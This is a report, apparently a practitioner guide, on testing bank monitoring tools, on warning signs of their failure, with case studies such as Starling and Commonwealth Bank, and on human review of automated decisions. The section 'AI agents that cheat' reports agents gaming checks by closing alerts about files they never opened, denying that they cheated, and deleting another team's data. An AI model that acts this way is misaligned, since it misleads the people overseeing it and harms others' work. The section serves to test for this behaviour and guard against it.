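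If the tool flags 160 of 200 seeded cases, its measured recall is 80%, with a margin of error of 1.96 × √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 200), or about 5.5 percentage points. Its true recall on cases like these is therefore probably between 74.5% and 85.5%. A test of this size is easily precise enough to detect a fall to 50%, but not a fall to 77%. Halving the margin would take 800 cases.

The seeds should enter the system where real payments do. If testers load them straight into the monitor, they bypass the data feed, and the test will succeed even when the feed is broken. Someone must also keep a list of the seeds so that investigators don't report a fictitious shop to the authorities. Prosecutors may ask companies about a similar test of whistleblowing hotlines, in which someone tracks a report from start to finish.

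Seeded cases test only known patterns. Testers write them from past cases and published descriptions of laundering, and the vendor probably built the tool from the same material, which doesn't include new methods. The margin of 5.5 points allows for chance in the sample but not for this gap, so a bank should not tell its directors that the tool "catches 80% of money laundering" when the figure covers only the kinds of laundering the testers thought of. It would help to have a retired investigator or an outside firm invent a quarter of the cases, and to add a new seeded case whenever the police tell the bank about one it missed.

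### Measuring drift

Seeded tests take weeks to prepare, so banks also want a measure that a computer can calculate every night. A popular one is the population stability index, which analysts have long used for credit scores. It compares the current mix of customers, payments or scores with the mix when the bank last validated the tool. The index is the sum of (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) over all the categories, where *a* is a category's actual share now, *e* is its expected share, from the time of validation, and ln is the natural logarithm.

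Suppose that in February, 60% of the bank's payments were by card, 30% were ordinary transfers and 10% were instant payments. By October, card payments had fallen to 40% and instant payments had risen to 30%, while ordinary transfers had stayed at 30%.

| Channel | Expected share (*e*) | Actual share (*a*) | (*a* − *e*) × ln(*a*/*e*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.08 |
| Ordinary transfer | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
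| Instant payment | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.22 |
| Index | | | 0.30 |

By convention, a score below 0.1 means little change and a score above 0.25 is a warning. The bank scored 0.30, so it should investigate, although a score above 0.25 does not prove that the tool has stopped working. The score also depends on how the bank draws its categories. If it had grouped instant payments with ordinary transfers, the same change would have scored 0.16, which is below the warning level.

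The index does not measure accuracy. It might rise because the bank launched a popular payment app, even though the monitor still catches launderers as well as before. It might also stay at zero while recall collapses because criminals have changed what they do within each channel. A high score is a reason to run a seeded test early, but the test is still worth running when the score is low.

Banks should calculate the index for several variables, including the tool's scores and the age of customers' accounts. They should also track the share of blank fields and, for each channel, the share of alerts that lead to a report. That last figure would probably have revealed the fall in recall at the invented bank sooner than the index.

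### Testing again after a change

Some changes should lead to a new test regardless of the testing schedule, including a new software version, data source or product, a merger, a relevant change in the law, and any change to the threshold. Part 504 requires tests before and after installation because a tool may work on the test computer but fail with real data.

The bank does not need to run a full validation each time. After a small update, it can rerun the same 200 seeded cases and compare the results one by one, because the total can stay the same even when the tool catches different cases. If the old and new versions each catch 160 cases, but 25 of the new version's are different, the update has made the tool miss 25 cases it used to catch. After a merger, the data check matters most. After a change in the law, testers will need new cases because the old ones don't cover the new offence.

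How often to test a tool when nothing obvious has changed is a matter of judgment. The OCC says its guidance never required small banks to validate their models every year. A program that sorts marketing emails needs far less testing than a tool that a bank's licence depends on. For the latter, a full validation every year, a seeded test every quarter and automatic data checks every day seem reasonable.

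### AI agents that cheat

An AI agent might read an alert, open the customer's file, search the news and write the reason for closing the case. Testers can measure its recall like any other tool's, but unlike a scoring model, it may also close an alert with a convincing paragraph about a file it never opened. Researchers call this reward hacking, or cheating, because the agent satisfies the check on a task without properly doing the task.

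How often agents cheat varies widely by model. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. For each of 20 models, it gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the rates ran from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

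There is no particular reason to think those rates would carry over to the bank's 20,780 monthly alerts, since closing alerts is a different job. If they did, the best model would cheat on about 170 alerts a month and the worst on about 13,000. The rates are also imprecise. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, according to Faisal. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself, but it also sells private ones to AI developers.

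The tracker is more useful as a reason to retest. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs, more than three times the rate of Opus 5.5. Two of Google's Gemini 4 models, Neon and Hydrogen, cheated in 8.0% and 18.6% of runs. A vendor that switches to a cheaper model from the same developer may change how often the agent cheats, even if the product's name and screens stay the same.

Asking an agent whether it cheated is a weak test. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not admit it when asked. Forbidding cheating is not enough either. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found that strict instructions reduced the cheating rate among 22 models from 33.0% to 8.5%.

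AI agents that work in teams need to be tested as teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents based on six leading models. When the agents learned that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, before there was any teammate's work to copy. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% still cheated. The cheating also carried over to new problems. Among agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

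A bank that plans to install fifty agents that share their notes should test all fifty together rather than one alone, with the same shared records and daily targets as the real work. Testers can plant alerts that an agent can decide correctly only by opening a particular document, then check the computer's own log to see whether the agent opened it. When they find a cheat, they should reject it and also remove it from the shared records. Vaid's agents were not investigating money laundering, so the bank will have to measure how often its own agents cheat, but its first test should assume that cheating is possible.

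### What testing costs

If reviewing an alert costs the bank $25, then at a recall of 80% the bank spends $519,500 a month on 20,780 alerts and finds 800 true cases, or $649 per case. At a recall of 50%, each true case found costs $1,024.

Cost per true case, a natural measure of efficiency, can badly mislead a board because it doesn't account for the suspicious payments a tool misses. For example, a vendor might offer a tool that halves the false alarms, from 2% of innocent payments to 1%, but catches only 60% of the suspicious ones. The bank would have 10,590 alerts a month and would pay $441 for each true case, almost a third less than before. It would also miss 400 suspicious payments a month instead of 200. Directors should always see the tool's recall, the share of suspicious payments it catches, alongside the cost per case.

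The average also doesn't show what it would cost to find more cases. If the bank lowered its threshold from 70 to 60, it would review 20,000 more alerts and find 100 more cases, at a cost of $5,000 per additional case. That may not be worth paying. Prosecutors may give a company credit for concentrating on its highest risks even if it fails to prevent an offence. The bank might do better to lower the threshold only for new accounts, where more of the missed cases are. But it can't choose sensibly without knowing what lies below the threshold.

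Testing costs little compared with reviewing alerts if the bank chooses its tests well. At $25 a review, a random sample of 14,700 unflagged payments costs $367,500 and may turn up only one case. A sample of 600 payments just below the threshold costs $15,000, and 200 seeded cases cost $30,000 if each takes $150 of staff time. Running the below-threshold sample and the seeded cases every quarter would cost $180,000 a year, about 3% of what the bank spends on reviewing alerts. Prosecutors may also ask whether a company spends far more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting misconduct, and a bank that refused to spend the 3% would struggle to answer.

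A small bank with a fiftieth of the payments and far fewer staff could still run a seeded test, although random sampling would be hopeless for it. The precision of a seeded test depends on the number of seeds and hardly at all on the size of the bank. With 50 seeded cases, the bank could measure a recall of 80% to within about 11 points for $7,500, which is enough to find out whether its tool is badly broken.

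### A one-page report for the board

The invented bank's directors used to receive a table of totals. After a test in October 2026, they might receive this page instead.

*Payment monitor: report to the board, October 2026*

*Owner: Maria Lopes, chief compliance officer. Tested by the model-testing team, which does not report to her.*

The monitor is missing almost all suspicious instant payments. Since the 14 May update, it has received these payments without the sender's account age, which it needs to score them. Testers found the fault on 12 October. The vendor expects to repair it by 6 November.

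| Measure | February | October | Limit set by the board |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeded cases caught | 160 of 200 (80%) | 100 of 200 (50%) | At least 70% |
| Seeded instant payments caught | 64 of 80 | 4 of 80 | |
| Other seeded cases caught | 96 of 120 | 96 of 120 | |
| Payments arriving with complete data | 99.9% | 70% | At least 99.5% |
| Change in the mix of payments (stability index) | Baseline | 0.30 | Investigate above 0.25 |
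| Alerts | 20,780 | 20,480 | |
| Alerts that led to a report | 800 | 500 | Explain any change above 15% |
| Review cost per true case | $649 | $1,024 | |

The seeded cases copy known laundering methods, so the monitor may miss a larger share of real cases than of seeded ones. The margin of error on the October result is about 7 points either way.

Nobody has tested foreign transfers yet; that test is due by 30 November. Payments by customers of the bank acquired in March still do not reach the monitor, and the technology department has not said when they will.

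Until the repair, investigators are checking by hand every instant payment above $3,000 from an account less than 30 days old.

The board is asked to approve $600,000 to run the repaired monitor over all instant payments since 14 May and review up to 24,000 further alerts. It must also decide whether the bank should stop opening accounts online until the repair is finished. Ms Lopes recommends stopping. The head of retail banking disagrees and will attend the meeting.

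## Warning signs that a monitoring tool has failed

The October test found a fault that had been in the hypothetical bank's monitor since May. For five months the monitor missed almost every suspicious instant payment, and nobody told the directors. By Matera's account of Delaware law on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, they would probably not be liable for those months, because a board "cannot consciously disregard a warning that never materializes". Holding directors liable merely for failing to detect a risk would replace the requirement of bad faith with a test of carelessness.

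Oddly, this would seem to give the best defence to directors whose tool detected nothing, because the worse a monitor works, the fewer warnings reach the board.

### When silence is a warning

Matera's solution is to look for "second-order red flags", which concern the monitoring tool instead of the customers. The number of alerts may fall, or stay level for no apparent reason. The board may learn that the tool has missed real cases. Or the tool's output may conflict with outside evidence, such as a regulator's questions, an enforcement action or a whistleblower's complaint. Once directors receive such a red flag, they are no longer ignorant, and if they do nothing, a court may infer that they consciously disregarded it.

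A lack of alerts is a warning sign only if the tool would normally have raised several in that time. If alerts arrive independently and at a steady average rate, the chance of a period with none is e^(−*m*), where *m* is the number the bank would expect in that period. A filter that averages one alert every seven months has a 37% chance of raising none in seven months, so this is no cause for concern. For a filter that averages one a month, the chance of raising none in seven months is about one in 1,100. If the bank expected three alerts and saw none, someone should find out why, because the chance of that is only about 5% when the filter is working normally. Real alerts often come in bursts, for instance when a government adds names to a sanctions list, so the formula somewhat understates the chance of a period with no alerts. A bank can use the formula, even as a rough guide, only if it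 has estimated how many alerts to expect.

### Seven months without an alert at Starling

Starling, a British digital bank, grew from about 43,000 customers in 2017 to 3.6 million in 2023, according to the FCA. Its screening system was meant to check customers against the UK's list of people under financial sanctions. From July 2017, a wrong setting made the system check individual customers against only those listed people who had UK citizenship or residence. The FCA's 2024 penalty notice shows that this was 39 of the 3,088 people on the list.

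Between 1 July 2022 and 30 January 2023, Starling's system raised no sanctions alerts about individual customers. Nobody noticed, because Starling produced no regular figures on the number of alerts. It also had no record of ever testing the system. When it corrected the setting and screened its 3.5 million active customers again, it got about 48,000 alerts. At that rate, every 10,000 new customers should have produced about 137 alerts, so anyone counting alerts would have become suspicious within days.

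Starling had also received an outside warning. On 11 March 2021 the FCA wrote that the bank, contrary to its own policy, was screening customers only against listed individuals known to live in the UK or have links to it. The FCA added that Starling had given little reason for accepting the risk. The bank's compliance staff identified the wrong setting nearly 23 months later. It is hard to see why the discovery came as a surprise. Perhaps managers who had read the letter thought of the narrow screening as a policy they could defend or revise in their own time, and did not ask whether the software was working.

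At least one person under sanctions opened an account with Starling. The FCA fined the bank £28,959,426, after a 30% discount for settling. The fine also covered the 54,359 accounts that Starling opened for high-risk customers after agreeing not to.

### An alert count that could not rise

Suppose a bank's software sends investigators the 500 most suspicious payments each month and discards the rest. If money laundering doubles, the investigators still get 500 alerts, so a director who sees only the number of alerts will see no sign of the increase.

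According to FinCEN, U.S. Bank, a large American bank, capped the number of alerts its monitoring software generated and employed too few people to review them. The software itself did not break. Bethencourt writes in *FinCEN Fines Former Compliance Executive for AML Failures* that these limits delayed or prevented thousands of suspicious activity reports.

U.S. Bank had good evidence of what it was missing. FinCEN said in its 2018 case against the bank that staff had sampled transactions just outside the alert limits and found that between 30% and 80% of them warranted a report. The bank responded by ending the sampling. At the invented bank, one in 200 such transactions warranted a report.

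Michael LaFontaine was the bank's chief operational risk officer from June 2012 to June 2014. According to Banking Dive, FinCEN's director, Kenneth Blanco, said that subordinates and regulators had warned LaFontaine that the caps were "dangerous and ill-advised". In 2018 the authorities imposed more than $613 million in fines and forfeitures on the bank, and in 2020 FinCEN made LaFontaine pay $450,000 personally.

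A director can find out whether alerts are capped by asking how their number would change if crime doubled next month. If it would stay the same, the bank is deciding what counts as suspicious based on how many investigators it has.

### Two missing reports at Commonwealth Bank

Software that fails to file a report will probably fail in the same way for every similar case, unlike a clerk, whose missed report may be a single lapse. Even one or two known misses by the software can therefore be a sign of thousands.

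Australian banks must report every cash transaction of A$10,000 or more to AUSTRAC, the country's financial intelligence agency, within ten business days. In May 2012, Commonwealth Bank introduced machines that counted cash deposits and credited them at once. Its reporting software found large deposits by searching for two transaction codes, and this worked when the bank tested it at launch. In November 2012, the bank gave some cash deposits a third code, 5000, to fix a confusing error message that customers were seeing in online banking. Nobody added the new code to the search, so over nearly three years the bank failed to report 53,506 deposits worth A$624.7 million on time. Commonwealth Bank's *CBA and AUSTRAC resolve AML/CTF proceedings subject to Federal Court approval* (2018) includes the facts agreed by the bank and AUSTRAC.

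Those deposits were about 95% of the large cash deposits made through the machines, but only 2.3% of the bank's reports of large cash transactions, most of which came from elsewhere. The failure therefore didn't show in the overall total. A separate count for the machines would have shown very few reports while customers were depositing rapidly growing amounts of cash through the machines.

Staff came close to finding the fault in 2013. Their emails appear in the Federal Court of Australia's judgment in a shareholder case, *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v Commonwealth Bank of Australia Limited (No 5)* (2024). In August a compliance executive, preparing for a visit from AUSTRAC, asked whether the bank was reporting all large deposits from the machines. After three weeks of emails, colleagues assured him that it was. Staff then chose two deposits, of A$10,000 and A$10,500, to check. In October a technical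 analyst found that the bank had reported neither, and that both carried code 5000. He wrote that if the code should be in the search, "then that's a bigger issue", and suggested that another team find out. By 24 October the staff involved had concluded that the reporting system was "working as expected", and nobody pursued the question.

On 11 August 2015, 22 months later, AUSTRAC asked about two other deposits for which it could find no reports. The bank found the cause, told AUSTRAC about the wider problem on 8 September, and filed all the missing reports by 24 September. By then many were of little use, because the police can seldom trace cash that was moved years earlier. More than 1,600 of the deposits were linked to money-laundering syndicates that the federal police were investigating.

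A second fault shows that finding a problem is not enough. In October 2012, a merger of data from two systems began to leave blank the field that marked an account as personal or commercial. Some monitoring rules needed that field, so they did not work properly on 778,370 accounts, in some cases for less than a month and in others for more than two years. An employee noticed the blanks in June 2014 while writing new rules. The bank corrected the code that September, but it took until October 2015 to fill in the missing data, according to the agreed facts. (The 2024 judgment gives later dates, with the last inactive accounts corrected in September 2016.)

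The bank had also received more general warnings. In February 2011 the accounting firm PwC told it that nobody was checking whether all the data from its source systems reached the monitoring program. In a December 2013 report, the bank's internal auditors gave its money-laundering controls their worst rating, red. Ian Narev, the chief executive, later could not recall asking for or receiving that report, though he had received others.

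In July 2016, after the first fault had come to light, a risk assessment still rated the remaining risk from the machines as low. Staff reasoned that the monitoring must be working because the bank was filing suspicious matter reports about deposits through the machines. Those reports showed that the monitoring caught some suspicious deposits, but staff could not tell from them how many it missed.

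In the Federal Court of Australia's *Chief Executive Officer of the Australian Transaction Reports and Analysis Centre* (2018), Justice Yates ordered Commonwealth Bank to pay A$700 million for these and other breaches, none of them deliberate. Shareholders who sued the bank won no damages. Commonwealth Bank's *Final Appeal Orders in Shareholder Class Actions* (2025) reports that the appeal court found the bank had failed to disclose certain matters to the market in April 2017, but that the shareholders had not proved any loss. They have taken the case to the High Court of Australia, according to the court's *Zonia Holdings Pty Ltd v. Commonwealth Bank of Australia* page.

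### Ninety-seven emails before the market opened

Knight Capital's software sent a warning on the morning the firm lost $460 million. The firm used a program to split customers' orders and send them to exchanges. A technician had installed new code on seven of the program's eight servers but missed the last one, which still had an old function called Power Peg. From about 8:01 a.m., an internal system sent staff 97 emails describing an error as "Power Peg disabled". When trading opened at 9:30, the eighth server began sending orders without stopping.

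According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. Senior employees saw an enormous position building up when the market opened, but their screen did not display the limits to compare it with. Knight also had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. Technicians tried to repair the system while it was trading and removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well.

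Ten months earlier, Knight had lost nearly $7.5 million after a trading desk mistakenly kept using test data. Knight fixed that system and added a checklist item, but did not ask whether other systems could also send wrong orders.

### The people whom Horizon accused

Subpostmasters, who ran local branches of Britain's Post Office, recorded their sales and cash in Horizon, an accounting system that Fujitsu supplied. Faults in the software could make it show a shortfall when no money was missing. Subpostmasters complained, but the Post Office maintained that Horizon was accurate and relied on its figures to prosecute them. About 1,000 people were wrongly convicted between 1999 and 2015, according to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*.

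The public inquiry published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. Its chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, was satisfied that senior and some less senior employees "knew or at the least should have known" that Horizon could make errors (quoted in Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact on victims”*). Nigel Railton, the Post Office's current chair, admits in its *We apologise unreservedly* that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters".

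If a company installs new accounting software and then finds far more apparent theft among its staff, the increase is also evidence that the software may be faulty. A manager who reads only one complaint can't see this pattern, and may reasonably suspect that the subpostmaster is careless or dishonest. Someone has to read the complaints together, and that person should not be the one who bought the software or runs the prosecutions.

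Who knew what, and when, is still partly unsettled. In July 2026, the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's home page still had only the first volume of its report, which is about the victims and their compensation. The police are waiting for the full report before recommending charges, according to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*.

### A monitor that mostly worked

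In November 2025 the Central Bank of Ireland fined Coinbase Europe, part of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, €21,464,734. The bank's *The Central Bank takes enforcement action against Coinbase Europe Limited* (2025) dates the breaches from April 2021 to March 2025. Coinbase's monitoring software applied 21 scenarios, each looking for particular signs of crime. Three coding errors meant that five of these scenarios did not screen every transaction in 2021 and 2022, according to the company's account in Insurance Journal's *Irish Regulator Fines Coinbase Europe 21.5 Million Euros Over Monitoring Failures* (2025). A sister company in the United States did much of the monitoring, but Coinbase Europe was still responsible for it and had failed to oversee it properly, according to the law firm A&L Goodbody's *Financial Regulation & Investigations*.

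The faults affected more than 30 million transactions worth €176 billion over 12 months, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. Coinbase says it corrected the code within two to three weeks of detecting the errors. Rescreening the old transactions took three years and led to 2,708 reports of suspicious transactions. Under the settlement, neither the company nor the central bank can say that those transactions involved crime.

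With 16 scenarios unaffected, the software would have kept producing alerts, so the total number of alerts would have been a poor guide to whether it was working properly. Random checks would not have helped much. If each report concerned one transaction, about one transaction in 11,000 was suspicious, and staff would have had to review some 33,000 for a 95% chance of finding at least one. Counting the transactions each scenario had screened would have taken far less work and exposed the fault, because five of the counts would have been too low.

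### How long the signs waited

| Case | Sign that the tool was failing | Who had it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| U.S. Bank | A cap on alerts, and warnings about it | A senior risk executive | Up to two years in his last post |
| Commonwealth Bank, cash reports | Two deposits the bank had not reported | Technical and compliance staff | 22 months until AUSTRAC asked |
| Commonwealth Bank, blank fields | Missing data on customers' accounts | An employee writing new rules | At least 16 months to full repair |
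| Starling | A letter from the regulator | The bank's management | Nearly 23 months until staff identified the fault |
| Starling | No alerts about individual customers | Nobody was counting | Seven months |
| Knight Capital | 97 automated emails | Staff who did not usually read them | 89 minutes until the market opened |
| Horizon | Complaints from users | The Post Office | Wrongful convictions over some 16 years |
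| Coinbase Europe | Five scenarios that screened too little | The company, once it detected the errors | Two to three weeks to repair, three years to re-screen |

Companies usually corrected the software quickly once someone accepted that it was broken. Commonwealth Bank added the missing code within about three weeks of AUSTRAC's question, and Starling corrected its setting in 11 days. The long delays came before the correction, while people did not investigate the warning signs they had, and after it, while the company worked through old cases. A response procedure should therefore concentrate on those two periods.

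### What to do when a sign appears

No single rule sets out how a company must respond when a monitoring tool is failing, but these cases suggest a procedure. The deadlines below are suggestions for a bank, and any shorter legal deadline overrides them.

| When | What to do | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| The same day | Record the sign and tell the tool's owner | Whoever notices it |
| At once, if the tool is causing losses | Switch it off | The person named in the inventory |
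| Within two working days | Follow one affected case through the system from start to finish | The owner, with a technician |
| The day someone confirms a fault | Begin manual checks or restrict the business | The owner |
| Within two more working days | Tell the chief executive, internal audit, the chair of the board's risk committee and the regulator | The owner |
| Within two weeks | Find out when the fault began, how many cases it affected and whether other tools share it | Technicians and internal audit |
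| Every month until the work is finished | Report to the board on the re-examination of past cases | The owner |

The record of a warning sign should stay open until someone has explained the particular case that prompted it. Commonwealth Bank closed the matter on the explanation that the software was "working as expected", but software can work as programmed and still leave the bank in breach of the law. Someone should have had to produce the two missing reports or explain why the law did not require them. Staff also need a second person to tell, such as the head of internal audit, in case the owner is the problem. At U.S. Bank, subordinates had already warned the executive who could lift the cap. If a vendor or sister company runs the tool, its staff should have to report signs to the same place.

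The person who can switch off a trading program needs a written rule for when to do so. Knight could have compared the number of orders leaving its program with the number entering it, and switched the program off if far more were leaving. Technicians should then repair it away from the live market.

A faulty payment monitor should usually stay on, because it still catches some crime. The bank should add manual checks for whatever the monitor is missing. If there are too many payments to check manually, it should restrict the business instead. Maria Lopes proposed this when she asked the invented bank's directors to stop opening accounts online. Commonwealth Bank eventually limited most customers' machine deposits to A$10,000 a day, which works whether or not the software detects anything. If a tool's output is used to accuse people, as Horizon's was, the company should suspend dismissals,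 demands for money and prosecutions that depend on it until someone has checked each case against independent evidence.

The re-examination has to go back to the day the fault began, which may be years before anyone noticed it. How long the review takes depends mainly on how much judgment each case needs. Commonwealth Bank could find its unreported deposits by searching for an amount and a code, so it filed more than 53,000 reports within weeks. Starling rescreened its customers in two weeks. But it had also been using the wrong kind of tool to screen payments, and reviewing nearly four million past payments produced 795,712 alerts and took 16 months.

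A bank with that much work should begin with accounts that are still open and have money in them, and should file each report as soon as it is ready. It also needs enough investigators. If ten investigators at the invented bank could each review 20 extra alerts a day, they would need 120 working days, or nearly six months, to review the 24,000 in Lopes's request. The directors should ask who will review the alerts before they approve the $600,000.

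Companies tend to tell the regulator too late because they want to know the full extent of the problem first. Starling reported its sanctions fault to the FCA 17 days after finding it, by which time it had corrected the setting and begun screening customers again. In July 2022, Starling discovered that a faulty control had let 294 people open new accounts after the bank had removed them as customers over financial crime concerns. It fixed the control within a day but waited about a month to tell the FCA, which later wrote that it was disappointed. After fining Coinbase, the Irish central bank said firms must report system failures "without delay", according to the broadcaster RTÉ.

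A first notice can be short, explaining only what the tool should have done, when the bank found the fault, and what staff are doing in the meantime. Firms must report some breaches to another authority as well. In Britain, for example, they must report breaches of financial sanctions to the Treasury's sanctions office at the earliest opportunity. A company should look up these duties when it writes the procedure, so that staff don't have to research them during an incident.

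### Are the signs clear only in hindsight?

People who missed these signs can fairly reply that they are much easier to recognise once the failure is known. Regulators publish orders about failures that turned out to be serious, so those orders leave out the many odd emails that turned out to be harmless. In *Bekier*, Justice Lee criticised ASIC for relying on dangers that became obvious only later. In the Commonwealth Bank shareholders' case, Justice Yates wrote that "with hindsight" staff should have investigated further in 2013, and that they would probably have found the fault. But he accepted that nobody had identified it at the time, and that those who knew about the two deposits were many levels below the bank's officers.

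The hindsight objection is weak where someone knew about the problem at the time. LaFontaine's subordinates warned him that the caps were dangerous. Starling had a letter describing its narrow screening, and Commonwealth Bank knew about the blank fields for over a year before it finished filling them in. In these cases the warning was clear when it arrived, and the fault lay in how people responded.

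The message "Power Peg disabled" would have meant little to most people at Knight, and it would be unfair to blame an employee for not predicting a $460 million loss from it. It is fairer to criticize Knight for lacking precautions that would have made sense whatever happened that day. The SEC pointed out that a second technician could have checked the installation, and that Knight needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a system. Similarly, Starling could have seen the value of testing its sanctions screening or counting the alerts without foreseeing its particular fault.

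The two deposits at Commonwealth Bank are an intermediate case, because someone suspected a problem but nobody finished looking into it. A fair judgment depends on what people knew at the time and how much effort it would have taken to learn more. In October 2013 the analyst knew that the bank had not reported two apparent cash deposits, and that both had the same code. One colleague could probably have told the analyst whether that code meant cash. Even without hindsight, it is reasonable to think that someone should have asked again. The emails never reached the chief executive's level, so it would take hindsight to say that the chief executive should have asked.

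Following up every oddity need not take much staff time. If a bank records 300 a year and each takes three hours to explain, the work takes 900 hours, or about half of one employee's working year.

The defence that nobody looked also protects individuals better than it protects companies. Commonwealth Bank paid A$700 million although none of its breaches was deliberate. People who stop looking because they dislike what they have found cannot honestly claim ignorance. U.S. Bank's staff, for example, already knew what the alert limits excluded when the bank ended the sampling.

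Directors can reduce the problem of hindsight by deciding in advance which changes will need an explanation. The invented bank's October report required an explanation for any change above 15% in the number of alerts that led to a report. That number had fallen 37.5%, from 800 to 500. If the board had set the limit before the May update, Lopes would have had to explain the fall as soon as it passed 15%, and nobody would have had to argue later about whether it was large enough to notice.

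## Making human review of automated decisions effective

The invented bank's monitor can raise an alert, but an investigator decides whether the bank reports the customer. Many companies similarly have a person review a tool's output before they refuse a loan, reject an insurance claim or close an account, partly because a person may have information that the tool lacks. The owner of the furniture shop, for instance, may have told her branch manager about a closing-down sale. A person can also recognise a case that the tool's builders didn't anticipate, and can listen to the customer's explanation. Legislators hope for the same benefits, and they also want someone to answer for the decision.

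A reviewer can do little to check an automated decision without enough time to read the case, information that the tool lacks, and authority to overrule it. She also must not suffer for overruling it. If she can agree with the tool in one click but must write a page of reasons and get a supervisor to sign it when she disagrees, she will seldom disagree when she is busy. An hourly target for closing cases has much the same effect.

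### Ten reviewers and 20,780 alerts

Time is the easiest of these to check. If the bank has ten reviewers who each work 160 hours a month, they have 1,600 hours, or 96,000 minutes, for the 20,780 alerts the monitor raises. That is about 4.6 minutes per alert, with no time set aside for holidays, meetings or writing. If 800 alerts lead to a report and each report takes an hour to write, the reviewers have only 2.3 minutes left to read each alert.

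The bank's budget of $25 per alert would pay for half an hour of review at $50 an hour. Spending that long on each alert would take 10,390 hours a month, the work of 65 people.

The bank could also divide the time unevenly. If reviewers spent one minute on each of the 18,000 lowest-scoring alerts, they would have 28 minutes for each of the other 2,780. That would be a much better use of the ten reviewers' time, but nobody can investigate a customer in a minute. The bank would in effect be relying on the tool's score to decide 18,000 cases a month, and should tell its directors so.

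### What European law requires

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, has applied since 25 May 2018. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them, as a loan refusal usually does. A company may still automate such a decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person explicitly consents. When it relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision.

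Under guidelines from Europe's data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid the rules on decisions based "solely" on automated processing by paying someone to approve every automated result. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and the review must be more than a token gesture.

The EU's Court of Justice held on 7 December 2023 that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to enter into, carry out or end a contract. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. An applicant who had been refused a loan asked SCHUFA for details of the score, but SCHUFA gave only general information and argued that the lender made the decision. According to the German court that referred the case, lenders refused almost every applicant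 with a poor score. If only the lender's final step counted, the applicant would have had to seek an explanation from a lender that did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling does not define "strongly". A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores would probably meet the test, while one that reads their files and refuses 60% might not. The case concerned an outside company's score, but the reasoning seems to apply equally to a bank's own score if staff nearly always follow it. How often reviewers overrule a tool may therefore become evidence of whether Article 22 applies.

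The European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR in November 2025, so companies should check the current text. Britain has already replaced its version. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. The Act gives companies more freedom to make such decisions as long as they provide safeguards, including human intervention on request.

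Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it. For some systems that identify people by their faces or other physical features, two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

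Article 14 does not apply yet. It and the deployer duties in Article 26 will apply to credit scoring and the other Annex III uses from 2 December 2027 (law firm Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*). For AI in products covered by EU safety laws (Annex I), the date is August 2028 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*). The amending regulation took effect on 27 July 2026 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026), six days before the original deadline for credit scoring.

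Even then, Article 14 will not set a minimum time per case or require anyone to test whether reviewers catch errors. Some laws require less. According to ECGI, a corporate governance institute, Washington State's facial recognition law defines meaningful review essentially as review by someone with "the authority to alter the decision".

### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

A reviewer with full authority over a decision may still exercise no judgment. In a lawsuit that began in California in 2023, patients allege that doctors at the American health insurer Cigna used a system called PxDx to deny more than 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Medical Economics traces both figures to the news organisation ProPublica. If they are right, the doctors spent about 100 hours in total on these requests.

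In its answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) denies the core allegations and denies that PxDx is an "algorithm". Cigna admits using PxDx to help pay for common, low-cost tests and treatments and to determine whether some services were medically necessary.

In 2025, Judge Dale Drozd of the US District Court for the Eastern District of California let part of the case go ahead (*Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss*). At that stage a judge must assume the allegations are true, so Drozd did not decide whether the doctors spent only 1.2 seconds on a request. The patients' insurance plans required a medical director to determine medical necessity. Drozd held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". California law also reserves denials based on medical necessity for licensed health professionals,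 and Drozd wrote that doctors who spend 1.2 seconds on a request cannot even oversee the algorithm.

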